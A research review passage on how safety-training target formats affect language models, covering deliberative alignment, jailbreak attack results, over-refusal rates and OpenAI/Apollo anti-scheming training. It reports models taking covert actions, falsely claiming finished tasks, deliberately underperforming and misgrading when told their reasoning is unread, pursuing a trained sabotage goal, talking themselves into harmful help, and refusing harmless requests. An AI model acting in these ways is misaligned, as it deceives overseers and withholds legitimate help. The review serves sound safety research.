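Alderete, Betageri and colleagues applied the answer-first order to a safety task in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026). They trained models with 400 million parameters only to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. One group produced the label through a new output layer with two options. A second group generated the word "safe" or "unsafe", and a third generated the word followed by a one-sentence reason. A larger model, Ministral 3 8B, wrote the reasons used for training after seeing each prompt and its correct label.

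The researchers trained models on each format in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates all 396 million weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, about 8 million here. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts.

| Target | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Label from a new output layer | 78.0% | 80.8% |
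| Verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Verdict, then reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

Adding a reason to the target raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and closed its gap with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning gained 1.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Alderete and colleagues had predicted that LoRA would fall further behind as the target became more demanding.

The 4.0 points may overstate the benefit of adding reasons. Halving LoRA's learning rate improved the verdict-only model by 1.7 points, and the researchers did not retrain the version with reasons at that rate. In a matching encoder, a type of model that reads the whole prompt in both directions, LoRA's deficit disappeared without any reasons once the researchers tuned both learning rates in the same way. So a finding that one training method beats another may hold only for a particular target and learning rate.

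To find out which property of the reasons helped, the researchers retrained the LoRA model with three substitutes. The first was a fixed sentence that matched the average length of a reason but had no useful content. The second was a reason taken from another prompt with the same label, so it agreed with the verdict but described the wrong prompt. The third was a reason taken from any other prompt, so it might not even agree with the verdict. The last column shows how often each model flagged harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from the OR-Bench test set.

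| Text after the verdict | Balanced accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| Reason for any other prompt | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| Reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| Reason for this prompt | 82.7% | 29.1% |

Length alone did not help. The model gained most from the prompt's own reason, so content specific to the prompt did help. Agreement with the label seems to matter less, since it accounts for only a 0.8-point difference between the two sets of borrowed reasons.

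It is surprising that borrowed reasons helped, because they match the prompt only by chance. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which that sentence added almost nothing to the training loss, but the borrowed reasons stayed hard to predict throughout. Perhaps predicting varied sentences about harm teaches the model something useful even when they are attached to the wrong prompts. However, the differences are small, and the runs with substitutes used a later version of the software than the two reference models, which could have shifted the results enough to change some conclusions.

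The reasons also helped on data unlike the training set. On WildJailbreak, a set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, the LoRA model's balanced accuracy rose from 55.7% to 69.0%. The model also caught 88.4% of harmful OR-Bench prompts, up from 81.8%, so it did not reduce its false alarms by flagging less overall. Even so, Ministral 3 8B did better with a prompt and no training, scoring 77.7% on WildJailbreak and flagging only 2.6% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts.

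Alderete and colleagues show the value of adding a reason after the verdict, but they did not train a version that gives the reason first, so their study does not show which order is better.

### Wrong steps and steps out of order

Li and colleagues studied training on long maths reasoning that comes before an answer, and found that disordered or missing steps lowered accuracy more than most wrong details did. They had another model split the reasoning into steps at each point of self-checking, backtracking or change of direction. They then altered a third, two-thirds or all of the steps and left the written solution at the end unchanged. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks. Accuracy was 56.7% before training and 66.3% after training on intact reasoning.

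| Change to the steps | One-third | Two-thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Replaced with steps from other problems | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Deleting steps also shortens the reasoning, which could itself lower accuracy. But replacing steps keeps the length roughly the same and hurt accuracy even more, so the shorter length can't fully explain the drop.

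Models trained on disordered steps learned to sound as if they were reasoning. After training on fully shuffled steps, more than 92% of responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on replaced steps sometimes wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". By contrast, models trained on otherwise intact reasoning with all phrases like "Wait" removed reached 63.0% accuracy. Removing only a fifth of these phrases gave 62.3%, so differences of a few points in this experiment may be noise.

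This is compatible with the finding by Wadhwa and colleagues that a model can learn almost as much from a shuffled rationale, because that was true only when the rationale came after the answer. When it came before, shuffling ruined accuracy in their experiment too. A model has to write that earlier rationale itself before answering, and a rationale it has learned to write in disorder gives it little help with the answer. A rationale that comes after the answer only has to provide a useful training signal.

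The tasks and models also differ. Wadhwa and colleagues trained models of at most about 2 billion parameters on questions that need one or two facts, where the important words may be enough to connect a question with its answer. Keeping only the 15 most influential tokens of each rationale, which averaged 36 tokens, worked about as well as keeping all of them. Words that only resembled the answer gave almost no benefit. Li and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on competition maths, where each step often depends on the one before. None of these experiments tested long, shuffled reasoning placed after the answer, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from position and how much from the task.

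### Choosing an order for safety targets

If a request is easy to judge, the evidence favours stating the decision first and then a reason specific to that request. A stock explanation would probably add little, like the fixed sentence in the classification study.

Kim and Kim's results seem to contradict this. Adding a rationale after the refusal statement made Llama refuse more harmless requests, while putting the rationale before the statement made it refuse fewer. One likely reason is that their safety data explained only refusals. Alderete and colleagues gave every prompt, including the safe ones, a verdict and a reason, so their models also learned what makes a suspicious-looking prompt harmless. A trainer who wants refusals to come first could try adding harmless prompts that look suspicious, with targets that start with a statement that the request is fine and then give the reason.

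Putting the reasoning before the answer makes more sense for requests that take several steps to judge, such as a coding task that hides a harmful goal. Developers use this order when they train models to reason about written safety rules before answering. The maths results from Lee and colleagues suggest hiding the correct verdict from the model that writes the reasoning, then keeping the examples whose reasoning reaches that verdict. If the model has to see the verdict, the instruction should ask it to derive the verdict rather than justify it.

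Li and colleagues' results suggest that a trainer who shortens or edits such reasoning should keep each step consistent with the ones before it. Their model learned despite wrong details, but this may not hold for safety training. A large model can already do arithmetic and can learn a method from examples with wrong digits. The training examples may be its only source for a developer's policy, however, so it could learn a misstated rule as written.

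## Training models to reason about written rules

A model trained on ordinary safety data has to infer the standard for judging requests from examples of refusals and helpful answers. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models, puts that standard into the training targets. The model learns to write reasoning that cites the developer's specification, a written statement of how the model should behave, and then to answer accordingly.

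### How a rule gets into the target

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the method, which has seven steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Take a request labelled with a safety category, such as illicit behaviour, and put the specification for that category in the system prompt.
3. Have the model write its reasoning, with references to the specification, and then an answer.
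4. Have a judge model that can read the specification score the results, and discard the poor ones.
5. Remove the specification from the prompt.
6. Fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
7. Continue with RL, using the same judge to score the model's outputs.

For the burglary request, a target might look like this:

*Reasoning:* The user wants to get into a neighbour's flat while she is away. The policy on illicit behaviour allows general information about locks but not instructions for a crime. Nothing suggests that she agreed, so this would be a crime and I should decline. *Answer:* I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.

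This is context distillation in which the trainer keeps the reasoning in the training target. Because the specification is not in the input, the model can predict the sentence about locks only if it has learned the rule. Training on the reasoning over many examples therefore teaches the model both the rules and a way of reasoning about them.

The model that writes the targets is given the rules and the category but apparently not the correct verdict. Lee and colleagues' maths results support this arrangement.

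In one of OpenAI's examples of the trained behaviour, a user asks o1 for an untraceable way to handle payments for a pornographic website, so that the police can't find them. The request is in ROT13, a simple code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, notes that running the site might be legal but that hiding from the police suggests otherwise, and applies the policy on facilitating wrongdoing. It then replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." This is still a stock refusal, but it comes after the reasoning, where Kim and Kim found that a refusal did less damage.

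### The contrast with Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI, also starts from written principles. A model judges responses against them, and its judgements become training labels. The model being trained learns from these labels which responses are better, but its targets don't contain the principles, so it has to infer why a question about killing a Python process is fine and one about killing a person is not.

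OpenAI argues that a model that has to infer the rules from examples needs more data and learns a less accurate boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests. Deliberative alignment uses the rules to select the training targets and includes them in the targets' text. These targets also give the model practice at applying the rules, which a list of rules alone would not.

*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sums up the method as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". This fairly describes the ingredients but leaves out the change that matters most for format, which is that the model now has to produce the rules itself.

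### Results on jailbreaks and false refusals

OpenAI compared o1 with three leading models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on jailbreaks from StrongREJECT and harmless requests from XSTest. The o1 models resisted jailbreaks better without refusing more harmless requests. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes similar checks, in which an automated grader looked for unsafe output and for refusals of harmless requests.

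These results show that a developer can use the method in a leading model without making it refuse everything. They don't show how much the written rules contributed, because o1 differed from the other models in many ways, including its ability to reason at length. The jailbreaks also came from a time when most models answered immediately. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi expected attackers to develop new jailbreaks aimed at the reasoning.

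Some evidence on attacks that adapt comes from smaller models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. Deliberative training reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 88% to 68% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

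### Refusals, rules and precedents

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, ran a better test of the format by pairing the same roughly 500 harmful requests with different kinds of target. One set of targets contained only a stock refusal. Another contained reasoning based on detailed rules for the relevant category, as in deliberative alignment. A third contained reasoning written by a model that saw example cases and a short general rule, such as to reflect on social norms and the law.

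Jin and colleagues compare the rules to statutes and the cases to precedents. In their example, a teacher wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would forbid this, but a suitable precedent would draw attention to who owns the target and whether the code could harm anyone else.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which does not normally reason before answering, and Deepthought-8B, which does. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT under PAIR and under PAP, which rewords requests to make them more persuasive. The last row shows results for an RL method that Jin and colleagues developed afterwards.

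| Training | Llama, PAIR | Llama, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Stock refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning from a short rule and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |
| RL with a short rule and cases | 20.4% | 8.1% | 76.2% | 23.0% |

Cases worked better than detailed rules on every measure here, and Jin and colleagues also found that cases reduced helpfulness less. But in Deepthought, the models trained on stock refusals resisted attacks best by a wide margin, even compared with the RL version. They also refused many more harmless requests. Adding reasoning therefore reduced false refusals but, at least in Deepthought, made the models somewhat less resistant to attack.

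It is unclear how much the cases helped, because the researchers added them and cut the rules to almost nothing at the same time. A short rule without cases might have done as well.

Putting rules in the prompt can also make a model easier to jailbreak. When the full specification was added to the prompt without any training, the PAIR jailbreak attack's success rate rose from 44.4% to 78.3% against Llama-3-8B but fell from 84.0% to 55.8% against Deepthought. Jin and colleagues suspect that long lists make a model look for matching categories and overlook harms that are not listed. The opposite result for Deepthought suggests that a model needs some reasoning skill to benefit from a specification. This matters for deliberative alignment because a model generates the training targets by reading the rules.

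### Looking rules up instead of memorising them

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, object to putting any rules in the training targets. They argue that a model trained this way comes to associate recalling a rule with refusing. They instead keep 107 rules in an external document and train the model to decide whether to look any of them up.

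They first trained the model by SFT on examples with and without rule lookups, then used RL. During RL the model tended to look up the rules more and more often, so they gave extra weight to the rarer choice among the responses to each request. If N of the G responses made the same choice, each of those N responses had a weight proportional to (G/N)^τ, where τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1, six lookups and two direct answers, each direct answer would count three times as much as each lookup, before any limits on the weights.

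The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The rule-citing version was trained on STAR-1, a safety reasoning dataset made in a similar way to OpenAI's.

| Version | Safe responses, average | False refusals, average | False refusals, OR-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9% | 5.1% | 15.1% |
| Rule-citing reasoning, SFT | 91.2% | 18.9% | 54.5% |
| Lookups, SFT | 97.2% | 15.0% | 43.8% |
| Lookups, SFT then RL | 99.0% | 4.3% | 5.2% |

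The final model's strong results are weak evidence that memorising rules causes false refusals. After SFT alone, the model with lookups refused nearly as many harmless requests as the one trained on rule-citing reasoning. Most of the improvement came with RL, which explicitly rewarded answering harmless requests. A fair test would apply the same RL to a model trained to memorise the rules.

The last column probably overstates the method's benefit too, because the harmless training requests came from a larger OR-Bench collection. Wang and colleagues also used Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, both to compute rewards and to grade the results, so RL could have trained the model to score well with that classifier. The gain was smaller on XSTest, which was not a source of training requests. False refusals there fell from 12.4% after SFT to 5.6% after RL, compared with 3.2% for the original model.

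### What SFT and RL contribute

According to OpenAI, SFT gives the model an initial habit of safe reasoning, and RL teaches it to use that reasoning more effectively. Results from the smaller studies are broadly consistent with this. For Llama, SFT on Jin and colleagues' case-based reasoning reduced compliance with XSTest's harmless requests from 88.0% to 85.2%, while compliance was 89.1% with their RL method. RL also improved resistance to both attacks.

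Their RL reward was −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without any reasoning and 1 for refusing after reasoning. Since every training request was harmful, a model that reasoned and then refused everything would have earned the highest possible reward. A penalty on KL divergence from the earlier model discouraged this.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports evidence to the contrary. Researchers trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on only Gemini's SFT data. The resulting models scored much like the finished ones on tests of unsafe responses, false refusals and cheating at coding tasks. The researchers conclude that SFT is a good place to intervene, although they limit the claim to Gemini. One reader suggested that Gemini's safety RL might be ineffective, which the experiment can't rule out. The experiment also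 didn't test deliberative alignment. Still, the results suggest that training targets matter a great deal even in a very large model that later goes through RL.

### When one model teaches another

OpenAI had a model write reasoning for its own training. Other developers often take the reasoning from a stronger model. Pathmanathan and Huang studied this second approach with seven teacher models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion. Each teacher was given a request and the relevant policy. A safety classifier filtered the teachers' outputs, and the students trained on the rest without seeing the policy.

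Larger teachers gave safer responses but didn't reliably produce safer students. A weak teacher could also damage a student's other abilities. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost roughly half its score on general tests after training on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. A trainer who measured only safety would miss this loss.

The students' safety was also inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request. In many cases where a student's single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe responses often still contained policy-style reasoning.

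To see where the unsafe responses came from, they compared each trained student with the same model before training. For a request and response of L tokens, they calculated the average

D = (1/L) Σ D_KL(p_trained(· | t_<l) || p_before(· | t_<l))

where t_<l is the text before token l. Unsafe responses had lower values, so the trained model's predictions had moved less from the original's on those responses. The two models' internal activity at the final token was also more similar. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the base model, by which they mean the student before this training.

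This is plausible but partly true by definition. If training teaches a model to refuse, the responses that still comply are likely the ones training changed least. The measurement does not show why training failed in those cases.

When the researchers generated eight responses and picked the one whose internal activity least resembled the original model's, attack success fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 8% on maths and 11% on general knowledge. After RL, the same selection still reduced attack success by 22% to 48%, so RL had not removed the inconsistency. The selection barely helped ordinary instruction-tuned models, which suggests that the pattern is related to teaching a model to reason.

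### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, extended deliberative alignment from refusals to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

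The specification bans covert actions and strategic deception. It requires the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, to report violations, and to refuse and raise the matter with people if it cannot comply with the rules. It also says no argument about the greater good can override these principles. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about this text in a narrow set of situations where secretly breaking rules would be advantageous.

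The 26 test evaluations covered more than 180 environments, including software work, company settings and games. Separate researchers built them so that they would differ from the training tasks. The table shows the results alongside how often the models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, as reported in Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

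| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Mentions of being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The rise in test awareness makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. The researchers checked this by editing o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and less common when they added such thoughts.

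The recorded increase in test mentions is too small to explain the whole drop in covert responses. Even if every additional response that mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, that would account for only 2.2 points of o3's 12.6-point drop and 4.6 points of o4-mini's 8.4-point drop. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and nobody knows how often that happened. Other training can also raise awareness of tests. During an experimental RL run aimed only at capabilities, the rate of test mentions rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

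On prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, the improvement was much smaller. The rate of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured this rate differently and doesn't fully understand the gap. The gap may exist because models are less likely to mistake ordinary conversations for tests, in which case the 26 evaluations overstate the benefit.

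Apollo Research also found rare but serious failures after training. In some, the model acted covertly without considering the specification, and in others it discussed the specification and acted covertly anyway. In a few cases, it invented principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

Further training on coding and similar skills raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%. This is still far below the original 8.7%, but the model also began to treat the principles a little more like suggestions. A developer who trains in stages would therefore need to test again after the final stage.

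### Reciting a rule and being governed by it

A model that learns to write "the policy says" could just be imitating the style of text that cites rules. As one sign of this, Wang and colleagues found that models not yet trained on lookups sometimes made up rules and wrote as though they had retrieved them. The researchers had to add a penalty for this in RL.

The most direct evidence comes from Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* For each of four open reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time. The first word alone was a poor predictor, so the model's internal state held information that the text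 did not yet show.

They then cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight answers from each point. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, 4q(1 − q) measures how unsettled the outcome is, from 0 when all the answers agree to 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 after only a fifth of the reasoning. A constant 95% chance of refusal would give 0.19.

Much of the apparent weighing of arguments came too late to affect the verdict. Ri and colleagues looked for points where the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring help. In about 74% of these, at least 95% of the answers sampled just before the switch already agreed. Turning reasoning off left the usual verdict unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning did change verdicts, it made each model better on one type of request, harmful or harmless, and worse on the other.

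This is strong evidence against assuming that a long discussion of policy led to the decision that follows it, but weaker evidence that the rules have no influence. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision is not a failure when a request is clear. A model could also learn a rule from its targets and apply it before writing anything. Sin and colleagues' results with later explanations suggest this is possible.

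In the anti-scheming experiments, by contrast, editing o3's reasoning changed what it did next. Those tasks are longer than a chat request and give the model more choices to reason about. Both findings could be right, in which case reasoning about rules would matter least for simple refusals, where developers first used it.

Zvi takes the objection further, arguing that knowing a rule's details is different from following it as its authors would want. On this view, deliberative alignment helps a model that already has good aims make fewer mistakes within a written framework, but a model with bad aims would only get better at pursuing them. The method would also do little about harms the specification doesn't mention.

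Apollo and OpenAI addressed part of this in their hidden-goal experiment. They first trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor, identified to it as "GPT-5", and then gave it the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, and the model consistently followed the principles in ordinary tests. But when the researchers probed harder, they still found cases where it broke the principles to pursue the goal. They had not taught the model to resist the training, so the experiment doesn't test the situation that worries Zvi most.

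### Supervising the reasoning

Developers read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted, but training on that reasoning could make it less informative. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this to a school assignment in which pupils were graded on a written reflection about how they did their homework. They all described careful research in original sources, though they had used Wikipedia. A model rewarded for good-looking reasoning may likewise learn to produce it regardless of how it reached its answer.

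The essay replies that OpenAI selects reasoning only in the SFT stage and avoids grading it during RL. The distinction matters because SFT trains the model to imitate a fixed set of examples, while RL keeps rewarding whatever the judge scores highly, including any new way the model finds to get a high score. The essay adds that current models need their written reasoning to think well, which limits how far that text can diverge from the thinking it supports.

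Neither point fully removes the concern. SFT still teaches the model to cite the policy and reach an acceptable conclusion when it reasons about a sensitive request, so such reasoning becomes weaker evidence of what drove the answer. Rewarding only the answer can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. OpenAI itself says that reading a model's reasoning works only if training puts no pressure on that reasoning, and it urges developers to keep reasoning transparent. Its anti-scheming study depended on reading reasoning, because the researchers counted how often the models' reasoning mentioned being tested, and they had just trained those models to reason in a particular way.

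The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI had already used deliberative alignment on o3, yet o3's reasoning still revealed misconduct. In one test, the developers told the model that they could not read its reasoning and had it grade a record of itself deliberately underperforming. In rare cases, it accepted this claim in its reasoning and then misclassified the record on purpose. Apollo Research found such passages very useful but reports that the reasoning was sometimes ambiguous, ran to many pages and contained unusual vocabulary.

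Later methods have been less cautious than OpenAI's. Jin and colleagues give a refusal the full RL reward only if some reasoning comes before it, and Wang and colleagues penalise responses that omit reasoning. Both rewards depend on whether reasoning is present, not on its content, so they shape that content less than a grade for quality would. They could still teach a model to add a paragraph of reasoning to a decision it has already made.

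## Forms of safety reasoning in reasoning models

Training a chat model to reason can make it help with requests it would previously have refused. This can happen even when the training data is harmless, as with the long solutions to maths, science or coding problems that developers often use.

### Solving before judging

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave nine open reasoning models the harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the same models before reasoning training. They could still recognise harm, though. When asked directly, the three that Yong and Bach checked labelled 95% to 99% of the same requests unsafe.

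The reasoning often supplied an innocent explanation that the user had not given. Asked for a plan to steal shoppers' card details, one model wrote in its reasoning that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional, and then helped. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. One of the models had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, none of which contained phrases typical of self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user".

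To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach stopped the model after a sentence containing one and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They tracked two patterns in the model's internal activity, one linked to complying and one to representing the request as harmful. The original sentences raised the compliance pattern by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness pattern by 2.9, while the rewritten ones barely changed either. So reasoning can make a model more inclined to comply, even if, as Ri and colleagues found, many verdicts are settled early. The reasoning training had also made the model more inclined to comply before it wrote anything, so the reasoning itself is only part of the cause.

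*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the models' safety failures to the order of their reasoning steps. Reasoning written for maths and code first restates the problem and then solves it. In 985 of 1,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, the restatement came in the first paragraph. This order includes no step for judging whether the model should solve the problem at all.

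Telling the model to consider harm first did not reliably help. Asked to write a sexist email, one model reasoned that this would be unethical, then wrote it because the user had requested it. This shows that a model can recognise harm and still comply, but it doesn't show that the order of steps caused the failure, since a model that had become more compliant would do the same.

### Seven layouts for a harmful request

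Researchers have proposed several training targets as remedies. The table sketches how each might treat the earlier request about breaking into a neighbour's flat.

| Method | Sketch of the target |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | *Reasoning:* I should not answer this question. *Answer:* I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. |
| SafeChain | *Reasoning:* The user wants to get into a flat. Let me think about what that involves... (several paragraphs) *Answer:* A safe reply. |
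| STAR-1 | *Reasoning:* The policy on criminal behaviour rules out instructions for a burglary, so... *Answer:* A refusal with a reason. |
| SAFEPATH | *Reasoning:* Let's think about safety first (the target ends here) |
| AltTrain | *Reasoning:* The user is asking how to enter a flat. I think this instruction is harmful because it would help a burglar. Therefore, no further consideration is necessary. |
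| PreSafe | *Answer:* A refusal, with no reasoning before it. |
| ThinkSafe | *Reasoning:* The model's own account of why it should refuse. *Answer:* The model's own refusal. |

SafeChain, which Jiang and colleagues released in 2025, contains 40,000 examples of R1's reasoning and answers. They sampled five responses to each request and kept the request only if a safety classifier labeled all five safe.

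*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu et al., 2025) applies the idea of deliberative alignment to open models. The researchers collected about 41,000 harmful requests and gave R1 a policy for each request's category to use in its reasoning. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, relevance of the cited rules and soundness of the reasoning. Only 2,368 received full marks on all three, and the researchers kept 1,000 of those.

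*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains on just the opening of the reasoning. For a harmful request, only the eight tokens of "Let's think about safety first" count toward the loss, and the model then continues with whatever reasoning it would naturally write. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 20 steps and a minute and a half, compared with more than seven hours for direct refusal. The trained model also learned to repeat the phrase partway through its reasoning. It wrote the phrase an average of 1.7 times per StrongREJECT request and more than eight times under the PAIR attack, but only 0.22 times per maths problem.

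AltTrain, the method In and colleagues propose, keeps one sentence restating the request because reasoning models usually start that way. A one-sentence verdict from GPT-4o follows. The target for a harmful request ends there, without an answer, while the target for a harmless one continues with R1's original reasoning. The main dataset has about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.

PreSafe moves the decision ahead of the reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, train the model to refuse harmful requests at once and to reason as usual about harmless ones. They also train a small classifier to imitate a safer model's decisions. A temporary output layer then has to predict the classifier's verdict from the reasoning model's internal state before any reasoning starts. The full loss is

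L = L_SFT + λ L_decision

where λ sets the weight of the second part. The classifier and the extra layer play no part once training ends.

ThinkSafe is a form of context distillation. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, tell the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, collect its reasoning and answer, and discard anything a safety classifier rejects. They then train the same model on what remains, without the instruction. Their argument for using the model's own text starts from the identity

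D_KL(r || p) = −log α + D_KL(r || p⁺)

Here p is the original model, α is the probability that one of its responses passes the classifier, p⁺ is its distribution over the responses that pass, and r is the distribution of any other source of passing responses, such as a larger teacher. The first term is the same for every source, and the second is zero only if r equals p⁺. The model's own safe responses are therefore the safe targets that change it least. When α is small, few of the model's responses pass, so the researchers add the instruction, which moves the targets somewhat away from p⁺.

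### Safety, false refusals and reasoning ability

Safety training can make a reasoning model worse at reasoning, an effect that Huang and colleagues named the "safety tax" in 2025. Lee, Park and colleagues compared five of the seven layouts on the same models and tests. The table shows their results for two 8-billion-parameter models, a Qwen3 model and R1-Llama, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The harmful column averages results on three sets of harmful requests, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. False refusals are measured on XSTest, and reasoning is average accuracy on three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark.

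| Training | R1-Llama: harmful | False refusals | Reasoning | Qwen3: harmful | False refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| Direct refusal | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| SafeChain | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1% | 38.9% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| STAR-1 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% | 18.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| SAFEPATH | 49.7% | 0.4% | 66.4% | 27.1% | 1.2% | 78.6% |
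| ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% |

Direct refusal has the clearest drawback, since it made the models refuse between a third and a half of harmless requests. STAR-1 was safest for R1-Llama, and ThinkSafe was safest for Qwen3. The scoring may have favored ThinkSafe, because Llama-Guard-3 classifiers both filtered its training data and judged the results.

The effect of safety training on reasoning varied by model. R1-Llama lost three to five points on reasoning after training with direct refusal, SafeChain or STAR-1, but Qwen3 improved slightly after every kind of training. In a separate test, Lee, Park and colleagues swapped data between two models of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data written by DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its score fell well below the DeepSeek model's own, so imitating a weaker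 reasoner does not fully explain the loss. A mismatch in style is a plausible cause, and it would explain why a model's own text is safer to train on.

SafeChain did little to make R1-Llama safer and made Qwen3 more harmful. In and colleagues say this is because it preserves R1's habit of solving first, but its filter, which keeps a request only if all five sampled responses are safe, may also be a cause. If R1 answers a request safely half the time, all five samples pass only one time in 32, so the filter tends to remove the requests that most need a good example. When Lee, Park and colleagues applied the same filter to Qwen3-8B's own responses, without telling it to refuse, training did not make the model safer. ThinkSafe worked without prescribing an order of steps, which suggests that examples of refusing difficult requests matter at least as much as the order.

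SAFEPATH's row in the table conflicts with its developers' results. Using the same R1-Llama model, Jeung and colleagues reduced harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 37.3% to 0.0% and the success rate of PAIR attacks from 95.0% to 26.3%. Lee, Park and colleagues measured a drop on StrongREJECT from only 54.0% to 51.4%. However, they trained every method with LoRA, and SAFEPATH's training may have been too short for LoRA to teach the model even eight tokens, so their result is weak evidence against the layout. SAFEPATH also weakened reasoning somewhat in Jeung and colleagues' tests, where accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.4% to 84.0%, lower than with direct refusal.

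That comparison did not include AltTrain, but In and colleagues ran their own tests on R1-Llama. AltTrain reduced the average rate of harmful responses from 83.5% to 4.8%, compared with 17.6% for STAR-1. Models trained with AltTrain gave fewer harmful responses than those trained with STAR-1 at all five sizes tested, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At four of the five sizes, however, they refused more harmless requests and scored lower on maths and coding. The differences in maths and coding scores were mostly small, and one of the four benchmarks had only 30 problems.

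In and colleagues also removed AltTrain's steps one at a time. Removing the verdict on harm raised the rate of harmful responses from 14.3% to 31.5% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (R1-Qwen) and from 4.8% to 15.6% in R1-Llama. They conclude that every step is essential, but the evidence for the other steps is weaker. Dropping the restatement made both models safer and reduced reasoning ability only in R1-Llama. The stock closing sentence also seems to have a smaller effect than chance variation, since just rewording it changed R1-Qwen's false refusal rate from 31.6% to 20.4%.

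The content of training examples also matters when their layout stays the same. R1-Qwen responded safely 83.9% of the time when Wang, Tu and colleagues trained it on STAR-1 examples that GPT-4o had given lower scores, compared with 93.3% when they trained it on high-scoring examples.

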